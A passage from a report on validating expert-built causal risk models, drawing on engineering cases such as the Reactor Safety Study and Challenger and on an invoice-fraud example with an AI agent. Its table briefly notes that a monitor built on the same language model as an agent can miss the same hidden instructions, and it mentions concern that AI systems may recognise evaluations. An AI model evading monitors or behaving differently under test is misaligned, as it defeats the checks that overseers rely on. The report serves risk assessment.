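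For the truck unloading arm, one team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves accidentally, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team had to judge the other three, and those judgements largely determined its estimate. At ten deliveries a year, it estimated one failure in about 4,800 deliveries, compared with one in 1.7 million from the next most pessimistic team and one in 67 million from the most optimistic. Lauridsen and colleagues call the high estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that dropping it would reduce the spread to one or two orders of magnitude. But nothing in the exercise shows that it was wrong. A driver setting off before disconnecting is an obvious hazard, and the other teams may have relied on failure rates that left it out.

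Recalculating with shared assumptions didn't always bring the teams' estimates closer together. For the truck's tank, the spread grew because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold while the others changed little. Lauridsen and colleagues summarise the remaining differences, except for the truck arm, as one or two orders of magnitude, but their figures include ratios of 248 for a ship's tank, 615 for the ship's unloading arm and 3,133 for the truck's tank.

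The organisers of ASSURANCE couldn't measure how much of the disagreement came from structure and how much from numbers. The teams' models contained different events, so the organisers couldn't feed the same numbers into all of them and compare the results. They quantified only the disagreement over numbers and described the rest. The individual cases suggest that structure mattered a great deal, if structure includes the boundary of the system and the list of causes. In a rough rating of what affects the calculated risk, Lauridsen and colleagues gave the definition of the accident five stars and the various failure rates three or four.

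For the refrigerated storage tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanishes and releases its contents at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank breaks but the concrete wall around it holds the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof fails. In unfavourable weather, their estimates of how far a lethal concentration of gas would spread ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Asking experts for better probabilities could not have reduced that range, because the teams were modelling different failures.

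Disagreements of this size affect decisions. Some European planners restrict building near a plant wherever a resident's chance of dying in an accident at the plant would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. One team put the average radius of that zone at 125 metres, and another put it at 1,310 metres.

The teams agreed much better on which accidents were most likely. After the recalculation, all six put failure of the ship's unloading arm first, although their estimates ranged from once in 125 years to once in 77,000. They agreed less on the least likely accident. All six had originally put rupture of a truck's tank last, but only four still did. A panel whose numbers are unreliable may therefore still identify which risks to examine first, but it can't show that a risk is below a limit.

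The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident, instead of estimating frequencies, and reached almost the opposite ranking. It ranked accidents involving the truck's tank among the most likely and those involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers is not very informative unless someone also judges how good each barrier is. The same applies when an AI developer supports its safety case with a list of safeguards.

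### Ranges are too narrow

Disagreement between teams would do little harm if each team's uncertainty range covered the other teams' answers. In an early reliability exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues cite, the ranges were significantly narrower than the differences between teams. Someone who commissioned only one of those analyses would have had no way to tell that its range was too narrow.

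The best-known case is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Slovic and colleagues point out that it set its bounds on the probability of a core melt with a procedure that experiments had shown to produce overconfidence. In those experiments, people gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, but 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside them. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study had been a great advance but that "we are certain that the error bands are understated", though it couldn't say by how much. The committee blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistency in how the study carried uncertainty through its calculations. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

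Ranges that are too narrow can also make the expected risk too low, even when the middle value is right. Suppose a study gives a 90% confidence range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for the yearly probability of an accident, and assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The middle value is about 1 in 32,000 and the mean about 1 in 25,000. If the range should have been twice as wide on that scale, the middle value stays the same, but the mean rises to about 1 in 12,000 because the high values raise it more than the low ones reduce it. The expected number of accidents is then about twice the study's estimate.

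Even eminent experts can be overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the engineers' errors independent, this would happen only once in 128 tries. But as with related seed questions, a single unexpected property of the clay could have misled all seven, so the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than seven independent misses would be. It does show that consulting seven experts doesn't guarantee that one of them will be right.

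Engineers sometimes give no range at all. About one in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled, but Slovic and colleagues report that engineers typically didn't calculate the probability of failure. When the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers' unwarranted certainty that they had solved the problems that arose during construction.

### Institutions shape estimates

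After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. In an appendix to the presidential commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from roughly 1 in 100 flights, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

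The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two disasters was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least two was about one in a million.

Before the accident, the flight record couldn't have settled whether the engineers were right. Even if they were, there was a 79% chance that all 24 earlier missions would return safely, as they did. Feynman found that officials had nevertheless treated past success as evidence of safety. The rubber seals in the booster rockets were not supposed to erode at all, but on earlier flights hot gas had eroded some of them to a depth of about a third of their radius. Officials had described this as a safety factor of three.

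Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed it because they had lost touch with their engineers. Independent assessors would help a company with the first problem, but for the second it would need a way to get its engineers' estimates to the people who decide. Engineers aren't always the cautious ones, as the Teton Dam shows. Feynman's informal inquiries also don't show how common such gaps between managers' and engineers' estimates are.

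Institutions can influence an estimate even when nobody wants a low number. Lauridsen and colleagues list national traditions and regulators' prescribed methods among the reasons the ASSURANCE teams differed. Two teams that follow the same official handbook may agree closely because they both took their choices from it.

### What later practice changed

Some of the changes didn't depend on better estimates. After the Browns Ferry fire, American regulators required plants to protect the cables of backup systems from a single fire, for instance by separating them with a minimum distance or a fire barrier. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, from nuclear power to finance, combine firm requirements like this with probability estimates. They argue that AI needs the same combination, but that developers can't yet offer strong guarantees about systems whose inner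 workings they don't understand. Developers can still impose firm rules on the deployment setting, such as denying an invoice agent permission to change bank details.

Nuclear analysts also changed how they consult experts. NUREG-1150, the NRC's successor to the Reactor Safety Study, covered five American plants. Critics objected to how its first draft, in 1987, handled expert judgement. For the final version in 1990, the analysts recruited panels that included outside specialists and trained them to state probabilities. The experts had time to study each question and could break it down in their own way. Interviewers then questioned them individually and recorded their reasons. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights and presented the report's results as distributions instead of relying on single figures.

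In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute separately estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, and their average estimates differed widely. One expert's model of how the ground shakes had greatly raised Livermore's average. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. Its 1997 report concluded that many of the main pitfalls in these analyses were procedural rather than technical.

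SSHAC's method separates roles that earlier studies had mixed together. *Resource experts* supply data, and *proponents* argue for a particular model. *Evaluators* must set aside their own favourites and weigh all the models that experts in the field take seriously. They aim to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold, a standard similar to SHELF's rational impartial observer. In the more demanding versions, independent reviewers follow the work from the start, when they can still change it. On an AI risk panel, the laboratory's own staff could serve as resource experts and proponents but not as evaluators.

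There is little evidence that these procedures made estimates more accurate, mainly because the quantities are so hard to observe. If a certain level of shaking has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year at a plant, watching 100 plants for ten years gives only about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. ASSURANCE provides some indirect evidence about agreement. Stating the question more precisely reduced one ratio from 20,000 to 6, but it barely changed the ratio for the truck unloading arm, where the teams differed about the causes. It seems reasonable to expect a good procedure to remove misunderstandings and expose disagreements, but not to supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has.

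### When is expert judgement valid?

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, ask why anyone should expect experts to estimate safety risks well. They distinguish two meanings of "expert": someone whose opinion carries extra weight because of their qualifications and experience, and someone who makes especially accurate forecasts. Safety analysts usually choose people who fit the first definition and hope they also fit the second.

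Rae and Alexander consider three advantages that experts might have: private information, an understanding of the mechanisms that produce the outcome, and unusual skill at forecasting in general. Private information and forecasting skill help when past data are a good guide to the future, but major accidents are too rare to provide much data. Understanding the mechanisms can help in new situations, provided somebody does understand them. They conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms".

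Rae and Alexander also argue that experts who disagree widely can't all be accurate. If two teams' estimates for the truck unloading arm differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one is badly wrong. Direct evidence about accuracy is scarce. They cite a review of eight studies comparing experts with the public, none of which measured whether the experts' risk estimates were right. In another study, insurance underwriters did only marginally better than lay people on some judgements, even though the researchers had chosen questions that resembled the underwriters' daily work.

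Rae and Alexander are less clear about whether combining experts' judgements helps. In their abstract, they accept that good elicitation methods, including combining several people's judgements, can improve estimates, and they report no evidence that complicated processing beats simple combination. In the paper's published highlights, they go further and deny both that experts' risk estimates are more accurate and that combining them improves validity. The abstract fits the evidence from seed questions better.

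Supporters of the Classical Model can reply that it has been tested on questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) also note that officials relied on it during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Rae and Alexander discuss an exchange between Cooke and two critics, Bolger and Rowe, who argue that these seed questions mostly reward skill at expressing uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little could outscore an overconfident specialist. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why good calibration on the seed questions shouldn't carry over to the questions that matter. Even if Cooke is right, being well calibrated wouldn't help the panel realize that a truck might drive off with the hose attached, or help the fraud investigator find out about busy weeks.

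Simple averaging can also fail, because one enormous error can dominate the result. *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Cooke's more recent analysis of expert data, finds that experts' percentage errors have very fat tails, so enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. For the truck unloading arm, the average of the six estimates is about 140 times the median, and one team's estimate accounts for over 99% of that average. Using the median would discard that team's answer, which would be a mistake if it was the only team to have considered the right causes. An analyst should find out why the estimate is so high before choosing between the average and the median.

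Rae and Alexander's test can help decide what to ask an AI risk panel. Some people understand the local mechanism that determines how often a reviewer misses a forgery in a busy week. The number of criminal groups that a future AI system will attract doesn't depend on a well-understood local mechanism of this kind, which may be partly why the ransomware panel disagreed so much about it. If a model needs both kinds of estimate, its builders should label the numbers that rest on the weaker kind of judgement.

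### Matching the failures to AI deployments

Failures of expert judgement in engineering won't necessarily recur in AI risk assessment. But omissions are probably even more likely in AI risk models, given Jackson and colleagues' warning that AI can fail in ways nobody listed. Touzet and colleagues provide some direct evidence on dependence, observing that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events are related. This is evidence about the models and doesn't show how often AI safeguards fail together.

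In the table, "AI evidence" means that a study of AI risk estimates has found something similar, and "analogy" means that the match is based on the engineering record.

| Failure | Likely form in an AI deployment | Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing causes | The panel overlooks a staff workaround or a newly granted permission | "Other causes" gets a few per cent and nobody can say what it contains | AI evidence: the ransomware experts' reasons included causes missing from the model |
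| Safeguards fail together | A monitor built on the same language model as the agent misses the same hidden instructions | The analyst multiplies average failure rates or just counts safeguards | Analogy for the failures; AI evidence that models overlook dependence |
| Analysts disagree | Two teams assess one agent but assume different tools, attackers or causes of harm | A single team did all the work, or the harm has only a one-line definition | AI evidence: the malware workshop's two groups ended 34 points apart on the hardest puzzle |
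| Ranges are too narrow | The range covers doubts about the numbers but none about the graph | New test results keep falling outside it | AI evidence for simulated experts; analogy for human panels |
| Institutions shape estimates | Managers report a lower risk than the staff who test the system | The figure falls as it moves up the organisation, or a short clean record serves as proof of safety | Analogy |

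## Testing the finished model

A company can test a model for these failures before relying on it. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The first four compare the model with opinions, past cases or altered versions of itself, and the last two check it against new data.

| Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| Review by other experts | People who didn't build the model find it plausible |
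| Replay of incidents | The model has room for failures that have already happened |
| Sensitivity analysis | The decision would survive the errors the analyst tried |
| Second panel | The result doesn't depend on who sat on the first one |
| Independence tests | The arrows fit the patterns in the records |
| Experiments | The model predicts what happens when somebody changes something |

### Review by experts who did not build the model

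The usual check is to ask the panel whether the model looks right. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, call this *face validity* and consider it the weakest kind of validity, because experts rarely disagree with their own judgement. They met the problem while working with Australian customs staff to build a network that models how long arriving passengers take to get through an airport. They recommend splitting the experts so that one group builds the model and another judges it.

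Their framework borrows seven kinds of validity from psychological testing, where researchers also have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence.

| Kind of validity | Question | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit what researchers know about the field? | Does research on fraud find that workload weakens checks? |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Would a clerk at another company recognise it? |
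| Content | Does it contain everything relevant and nothing else? | Should it include whether the forger knows who approves invoices? |
| Concurrent | Do its parts match the same parts of other models? | Does a model of expense claims treat reviewers the same way? |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Does it look like a model of forged cheques? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of other systems? | Could it just as well describe late payments? |
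| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system does? | Does the risk rise at the end of the month? |

Pitchforth and Mengersen want a model's reviewers to consider its arrows, the values of each variable and the probabilities separately. Mistakes in the values are easy to miss. For example, if a busy week has more than 300 invoices per reviewer and an ordinary week has fewer than 300, a week with exactly 300 fits neither value.

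Two of their tests require more than an opinion. In one, the facilitator mixes the panel's graph with plausible alternatives and asks new experts to pick the right one. With four graphs, five experts guessing at random would all pick the panel's about once in a thousand tries. In the other, the *extreme-conditions test*, the analyst sets variables to values that make the answer obvious. For example, if all three checks always fail, the model should show the company paying every forgery. The noisy-OR table discussed earlier would fail this test.

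The framework has no pass mark for validity. Pitchforth and Mengersen judge validity by accumulating evidence, and they had not yet applied the whole framework to their airport network. Outside reviewers can also share the panel's blind spots. A second group of fraud investigators might well approve a graph that omits busy weeks. But a review can improve a model even if it can't show that the model is right. In *Urinary tract infections in children*, Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022) built a diagnostic network with clinicians in Australia. After a validation workshop, they added a variable that summarises each child's pattern of symptoms.

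### Replaying incidents and near misses

To replay an incident, the analyst describes how it began, checks whether the graph has a path from that starting point to the outcome, and notes how likely the outcome was under the model. A panel that has read about an incident will draw a graph that includes it, so the facilitator should choose some incidents at random before the briefing and withhold them from the panel.

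Suppose the company withholds four incidents and the graph has a path for each. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a graph that covered only half of all incidents would pass this test one time in 16. If the graph covers all 20 of 20 withheld incidents, the company can be fairly confident that it covers at least 86% of such incidents. However, the sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed.

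The graph with busy weeks predicts that, out of 1,000 forgeries, the company pays about 20 and another 121 are near misses, which get past two of the three checks. The number of near misses is nearly useless for testing the graph, because the graph without busy weeks predicts almost the same number, 118. The two graphs differ more in which check catches the near misses. With busy weeks included, the agent is the only check that catches the forgery in 48 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 25 without them.

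The company's ordinary records don't contain that comparison, because the reviewer never sees what the agent rejects. They do show what happens to forgeries that get past the filter and the agent. The reviewer should miss 34% of these if the clerk's graph is right and 18% if the investigator's is. But only 6% of forgeries reach the reviewer, so a company that receives 34 a year would have about two cases a year to learn from.

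Records of AI incidents are worse. Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that reports vary widely between sources, especially on the amount of damage. Reports often lack detail about what the AI system did, and the usual lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's part in an attack even when another source confirms it. A mismatch between the model and a record could therefore come from errors or gaps in the record, so replays are better for finding paths missing from the model than for checking its probabilities.

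### Changing the numbers

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. If the analyst raises each of the six invoice probabilities by a fifth, one at a time, the share of forgeries paid stays at or below 2.45%, within the company's 3% limit. But if all six are a fifth too low, the true share is 4.13%. Changing one number at a time can make a decision look safer than it is, particularly when the same optimistic experts supplied all the numbers.

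Some conclusions from the children's infection network were more reliable than others. Some of its most important numbers concerned things nobody could observe, such as how readily each group of bacteria causes an infection. When eight experts compared one group with *E. coli* on this measure, their ratios ranged from 0.2 to 2.75. Ramsay and colleagues varied the uncertain inputs by 20% in either direction, and the predicted share of suspected infections that were real ranged from 44% to 87%. *E. coli* remained the most likely cause throughout. A hospital could therefore rely on the model to identify the most likely cause, but not to estimate how many children were really infected.

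The model also predicted laboratory results well. Given one sample that grew *E. coli* and one that didn't, it gave the sample that grew it the higher probability about 86% of the time. Laboratory cultures can miss infections or pick up contamination, so this result doesn't validate the model's estimate of the share of real infections. Its central estimate was 68%, the same as the experts' average, but the researchers had used the experts' estimates to set up the model.

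Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute for testing the model against outcomes, along with checking the stability of *Shapley values*. A Shapley value is one part's share of a total, calculated by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging what that part contributes. If the parts keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the inputs, the model is at least internally coherent. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make it accurate.

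The invoice checks can keep the same ranking even when the graph is wrong. Out of 100 forgeries, the Shapley values attribute about 35 stops to the reviewer, 34 to the filter and 29 to the agent. On the graph that wrongly leaves out busy weeks, they are 36, 35 and 29, so the order doesn't change. The ranking also doesn't identify the check whose removal would let the most forgeries through. On the correct graph that is the agent's, which ranks last because the calculation averages over arrangements the company would never use, such as having no other checks.

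### Changing the arrows

The analyst should also delete, reverse and add arrows, and then recalculate. Sharma and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on several versions of a graph to see how much each assumption matters. These are three changes to the clerk's graph, with each check's average failure rate held constant:

| Change | Paid with all checks | Paid with the filter off | Effect on the decision |
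|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04% | 5.4% | |
| Delete the arrow from busy week to filter misses | 1.08% | 5.4% | None |
| Reverse that arrow | 2.04% | 10.2% | The filter becomes worth more than the reviewer |
| Add an arrow from busy week to agent accepts | 3.2% | 7.0% | The company exceeds its 3% limit |

The last row assumes that the agent accepts 50% of forgeries in busy weeks and 25% in others, which still averages 30%. This might happen if hurried staff left out order numbers that the agent uses. A test that averaged results over the whole year would not reveal the difference, so the panel should have good evidence for leaving that arrow out.

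Varying the numbers on a single graph can also give a misleading idea of which ones matter. In the diabetes study, Zahoor and colleagues compared the clinical expert's graph with 11 graphs that programs derived from survey data. The probability of diabetes was most sensitive to age on some graphs and to general health on others, and on one graph it was not sensitive to any variable.

### What more information is worth

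Sensitivity analysis identifies the uncertain parts of a model. *Value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before making a decision, helps determine which of those parts are worth investigating.

Suppose the company receives 100 forgeries a year, each for $10,000, and is considering dropping the filter, which costs $45,000 a year. It gives the clerk's graph a probability of 80% and the auditor's 20%. On the clerk's graph, dropping the filter raises the share paid from 2.04% to 5.4%, an extra loss of $33,600. On the auditor's graph it rises to 10.2%, an extra loss of $81,600. The expected extra loss is

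0.8 × $33,600 + 0.2 × $81,600 = $43,200.

This is less than the filter costs, so the company should drop the filter if it has to decide now. There is a 20% chance that the auditor's graph is right, in which case dropping the filter loses $81,600 − $45,000, or $36,600. A test that showed which graph was right would prevent this mistake, so for a one-year decision it is worth 0.2 × $36,600, or $7,320, and a less reliable test would be worth less.

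If the filter cost only $30,000, the company should keep it whichever graph is correct. The graphs would still differ as much as before, but the test would be worth nothing for this decision because its result couldn't change what the company does.

### A second panel

A stronger test is to have another panel build its own model without seeing the first. The simplest measure of the difference between two graphs is the *structural Hamming distance*, which counts the pairs of variables that the graphs connect differently. The clerk's and investigator's graphs differ on two pairs.

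The number of differences between two graphs is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) tests a graph-learning program by comparing each result with a random graph that has the same number of arrows. Panels can be tested the same way. If two panels agree on the time order of the five invoice variables and each draws five of the ten possible arrows at random, their graphs will differ on five pairs of variables on average, and on two or fewer about 10% of the time. Close agreement between two small graphs therefore isn't strong evidence of skill.

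The count also favours graphs with few arrows. In the diabetes study, Zahoor and colleagues averaged the programs' graphs into one with 75 arrows and compared it with the expert's 37 high-confidence arrows. The averaged graph connected 20 of the expert's 37 pairs, three of them in the opposite direction, whereas a random graph with 75 arrows would connect only about 12. But with 17 arrows missing, 55 extra and three reversed, its distance from the expert's graph is 75, while a graph with no arrows at all would have a distance of 37.

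A more basic problem is that the count treats all arrows as equally important. *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* (2024) shows that a small change in structure can greatly alter what a graph implies. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) introduces the *structural intervention distance*, which instead counts the cause-and-effect pairs for which one graph would lead an analyst to the wrong effect. Suppose one rival panel adds an arrow from busy week to agent accepts, and another reverses the arrow from busy week to filter misses. Each graph differs from the clerk's on one pair of variables, but the added arrow makes none of the 20 possible effects wrong, while the reversed arrow makes five wrong, including the effect of the filter on payments.

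*Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) extends this approach to other ways of using a graph to estimate effects. For a risk panel, comparing the two graphs' answers to the company's question may be enough. These distances assume that both graphs have the same variables, which independent panels rarely choose. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) allows for unobserved variables.

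The company can use disagreements between the panels to identify which assumptions to investigate. When the panels agree, Jackson and colleagues think the estimate deserves more confidence if the models rest on different assumptions. The second panel should therefore have a different mix of employers and occupations, and the facilitator should give it the raw evidence instead of the first panel's summary.

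### Reading independences from a graph

The company can also compare a graph's predictions with its own records. Each missing arrow implies that two variables are independent, at least once certain other variables are known. A rule called *d-separation* finds these predictions, and *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013) shows that no other rule finds valid predictions that d-separation misses.

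To apply it, the analyst traces every route between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. A route is closed in either of two cases:

- It passes through a variable whose value is known, and the two arrows on the route don't both point into that variable.
- It passes through a variable that both arrows point into, and neither that variable nor anything it affects is known.

If every route is closed, the two variables should be independent.

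The clerk's graph has two paths between "filter misses" and "reviewer misses". The path through "busy week" is blocked once the analyst knows whether the week was busy. The path through "forgery paid" is already blocked, because both arrows point into that variable. The filter's misses should therefore be unrelated to the reviewer's within busy weeks and within ordinary weeks. The agent's mistakes should be unrelated to the filter's misses, the reviewer's misses and the kind of week.

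The second case matters when choosing records. If the company analyses only the forgeries it didn't pay, it will find that in ordinary weeks the reviewer missed 10% of those the filter caught but only 7.2% of those the filter missed. The rates differ because forgeries that both missed were sometimes paid, which excluded them from the sample. The filter's and reviewer's failures will therefore look related, and the company might reject a correct graph.

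*Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists these predictions, notes that the rule works in only one direction, since two variables can be independent even if the graph doesn't require it. It also notes that graphs with fewer arrows generally give more predictions to test. The investigator's graph requires the filter's and reviewer's misses to be independent over the whole year, so the records can easily refute it. A graph with all ten arrows requires no independence, so the records can't refute it this way.

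Large graphs imply many independences, but most follow from a few. One example graph in *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) implies 35,787, of which only 11 need testing. The number of tests matters because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly reject about 1,800 of 35,787 true independences.

A failed test shows that something is wrong but not what. In *Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (2023), researchers tested a graph of software development against data, found that two variables that were independent in the graph were related in the data, and proposed an arrow between them. That arrow may be right, but a missing common cause could produce the same pattern, as it did for the auditor. Data that suggested a new arrow also can't serve as an independent test of it.

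### Why wrong graphs can pass

Some graphs imply the same independences, so no test of this kind can tell them apart. For example, reversing the arrow from busy week to filter misses in the clerk's graph gives a second graph in which the two kinds of miss are still independent once the kind of week is known. Both graphs fit the same records, but they imply different effects of switching the filter off. As with other reversed arrows, asking whether the busy week or the filter misses came first can settle the arrow's direction.

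Predictive accuracy doesn't distinguish such graphs either. Zahoor and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how accurately their graphs predicted diabetes, although the structures were fundamentally different. Sharma and colleagues give a simulated example in which the true effect is 10, but an analyst who mistakes an intermediate step for a common cause estimates zero, with little apparent uncertainty. The analyst could not discover this mistake by collecting more data from the same source.

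Missing records make this worse. If the company never recorded its workload, neither the clerk's graph nor the auditor's makes a testable prediction about the filter and reviewer, so both would pass.

### Does the graph beat chance?

Real graphs nearly always fail some independence tests, so the analyst has to decide how many failures are too many. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold by comparing a graph with shuffled copies of itself. The program keeps the arrows in place, randomly reassigns the variable names, and counts how many of the independences implied by each shuffled graph fail in the data. If fewer than 5% of the copies do as well as the original, the original fits the data better than chance.

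Eulig and colleagues tried this on accepted graphs of proteins in immune cells, cars' fuel consumption and a cloud computing service. The graphs failed 8%, 50% and 22% of their independence tests. All three would be rejected under a standard that allows only the usual 5% of false alarms, but each did significantly better than its shuffled copies. On these datasets, the test generally rejected graphs from simulated experts who knew the links among 80% of the variables and guessed the rest. The researchers acknowledge that beating chance may seem a weak requirement. A graph can meet it and still lack an arrow that is crucial to a decision.

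The test also works only if shuffling the names can change the independences the graph implies. There are 120 ways to assign five names to the invoice graph, and two of them, the original and the one that swaps the filter and reviewer, imply the same independences. The best possible result is therefore 2/120, or 1.7%, which is low enough for the test to be useful. The investigator's graph has only four variables, and six of its 24 arrangements are equivalent because the three failures are interchangeable. At least 25% of the arrangements will always do as well as the original, so the test can't be used to judge this graph. Eulig and colleagues would call the graph not *falsifiable* by their method, which is different from being *falsified*. Checking directly whether the filter's and reviewer's misses are independent would still expose the error.

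### Planting forged invoices

The best way to make that check is to plant test forgeries, as the auditor did. Suppose the company plants 20 a week for 50 weeks, ten of them busy, and blocks the payments so that no money leaves its account. The filter and the reviewer again judge every forgery separately. These are the expected results:

| Weeks | Forgeries | Filter misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
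|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Busy | 200 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 68 | 36 |

The graph without busy weeks predicts that about 36 forgeries will get past both checks, but the actual number is about 68. This count typically varies by about five by chance, so a gap of 32 is overwhelming evidence that the graph is missing something. Separating the results for busy weeks from those for other weeks shows that the kind of week accounts for the whole gap.

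A test with only 100 forgeries would be less convincing, because the two predictions would be 3.6 and 6.8, and a count of five wouldn't show which is right. Counting only the payments would show that the company paid about 20 of 1,000 forgeries instead of the predicted 11, which suggests a problem but doesn't show which checks fail together.

Even 1,000 forgeries can leave errors undetected. For example, unusually skilful forgeries might fool both checks in ordinary weeks, so that both missed 12 instead of eight, but chance could easily explain a difference that small. Forgeries planted in the same week share its conditions, so 200 in a single busy week would be much weaker evidence than 20 in each of ten busy weeks. The planted forgeries also have to resemble real ones, and neither the staff nor the agent should be able to recognise them as tests. Participants in Jackson and colleagues'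 workshop raised the concern about tests being recognised for AI evaluations in general.

### Changing a safeguard

Planted forgeries show how the checks fail at present, but to test a prediction about a change, the company has to make the change. It could, for example, run the experiment suggested earlier for a seed question and switch the filter off for test invoices only. If it did this in randomly chosen weeks, about a hundred forgeries, spread over enough weeks, would probably distinguish the clerk's prediction of 18 misses in 100 from the 34 that follow from both the auditor's graph and the graph with the reversed arrow.

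This experiment is safe, but it doesn't test for the danger, raised in the first section, that extra invoices would make the reviewer skim. In the worst case, the reviewer would be as careless every week as in busy ones, and the company would pay 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of forgeries instead of 5.4%. Only a broader trial could reveal this. The company could start with one department for a few weeks, with an extra check before any payment goes out.

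A safer trial would lock the filter's settings in half of the busy weeks, chosen at random. If the clerk is right that somebody loosens them when the queue gets long, the filter should miss about 10% of planted forgeries in the locked weeks and 60% in the other busy weeks. A clear result would confirm both the arrow and the mechanism. Sharma and colleagues also recommend placebo tests, in which the analyst replaces the real change with a random one that can't have had an effect. The company could label weeks "locked" at random and repeat its calculation. If it still found a large effect, the analysis would be at fault.

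### What partial validation can establish

A company cannot cause a catastrophe to test its risk model. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can show a model of catastrophic risk is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the model is meant to prevent those outcomes. Workshop participants therefore proposed *partial validation*, which means testing some components of a model when the whole can't be tested.

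The main example is the randomised trial of human uplift. The analyst would compare the trial's result with the panel's estimate before using the result to update the model. Such trials may also become the only source of a baseline as more attackers adopt AI.

The laboratory trial of novices described in the first section put the ratio of success rates on a typical task between 0.74 and 2.62. This range is hard to reconcile with a panel estimate that the AI models of that time would triple a novice's chances, but it is compatible with a 50% increase or no increase at all. The trial also provides little evidence about people with more experience or about newer AI systems.

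Partial validation works best for finding errors. If a trial contradicts an estimate, the model needs correcting, regardless of its other parts. A trial that supports an estimate is weaker evidence about the model as a whole, because other parts may still be uncertain. For example, if a trial determines an attacker's chance of success to within 20% but the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of ten, the total risk is still uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

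The model can be wrong even if every component passes. A company that tested each check in a different month could confirm all three of the investigator's failure rates without discovering the common cause missing from the model. Partial validation should therefore test pairs of safeguards together, under the conditions most likely to weaken both.

Most experiments are too small to measure very small probabilities. If 1,000 staged attacks all fail, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% would succeed. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take around three million failures in a row. The company can instead measure larger probabilities and combine them on the graph, but as with seed questions, this helps only if the arrows are right.

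Test results and logs also reflect the conditions in which they were collected. Suppose the company grows and half its weeks become busy. The measured average of 2.04% would no longer apply, but the company could use the graph to combine the separate rates for busy and ordinary weeks and predict 4.65%. This is an advantage of a causal model over a simple average. However, it works only while those separate rates hold, and a new version of the agent or a forger who has learned how the filter works could change them suddenly. The company therefore needs to record the agent's version, the filter's settings and the workload with every result.

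## Documenting, auditing and updating the model

Test results are of little use to an outsider unless the company can also show which version of the causal model it tested and where the arrows and numbers came from. The law now requires some AI developers to assess their risks, but leaves most of this record-keeping to their discretion.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them, for example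 by demanding information or recalling a model, began a year later.

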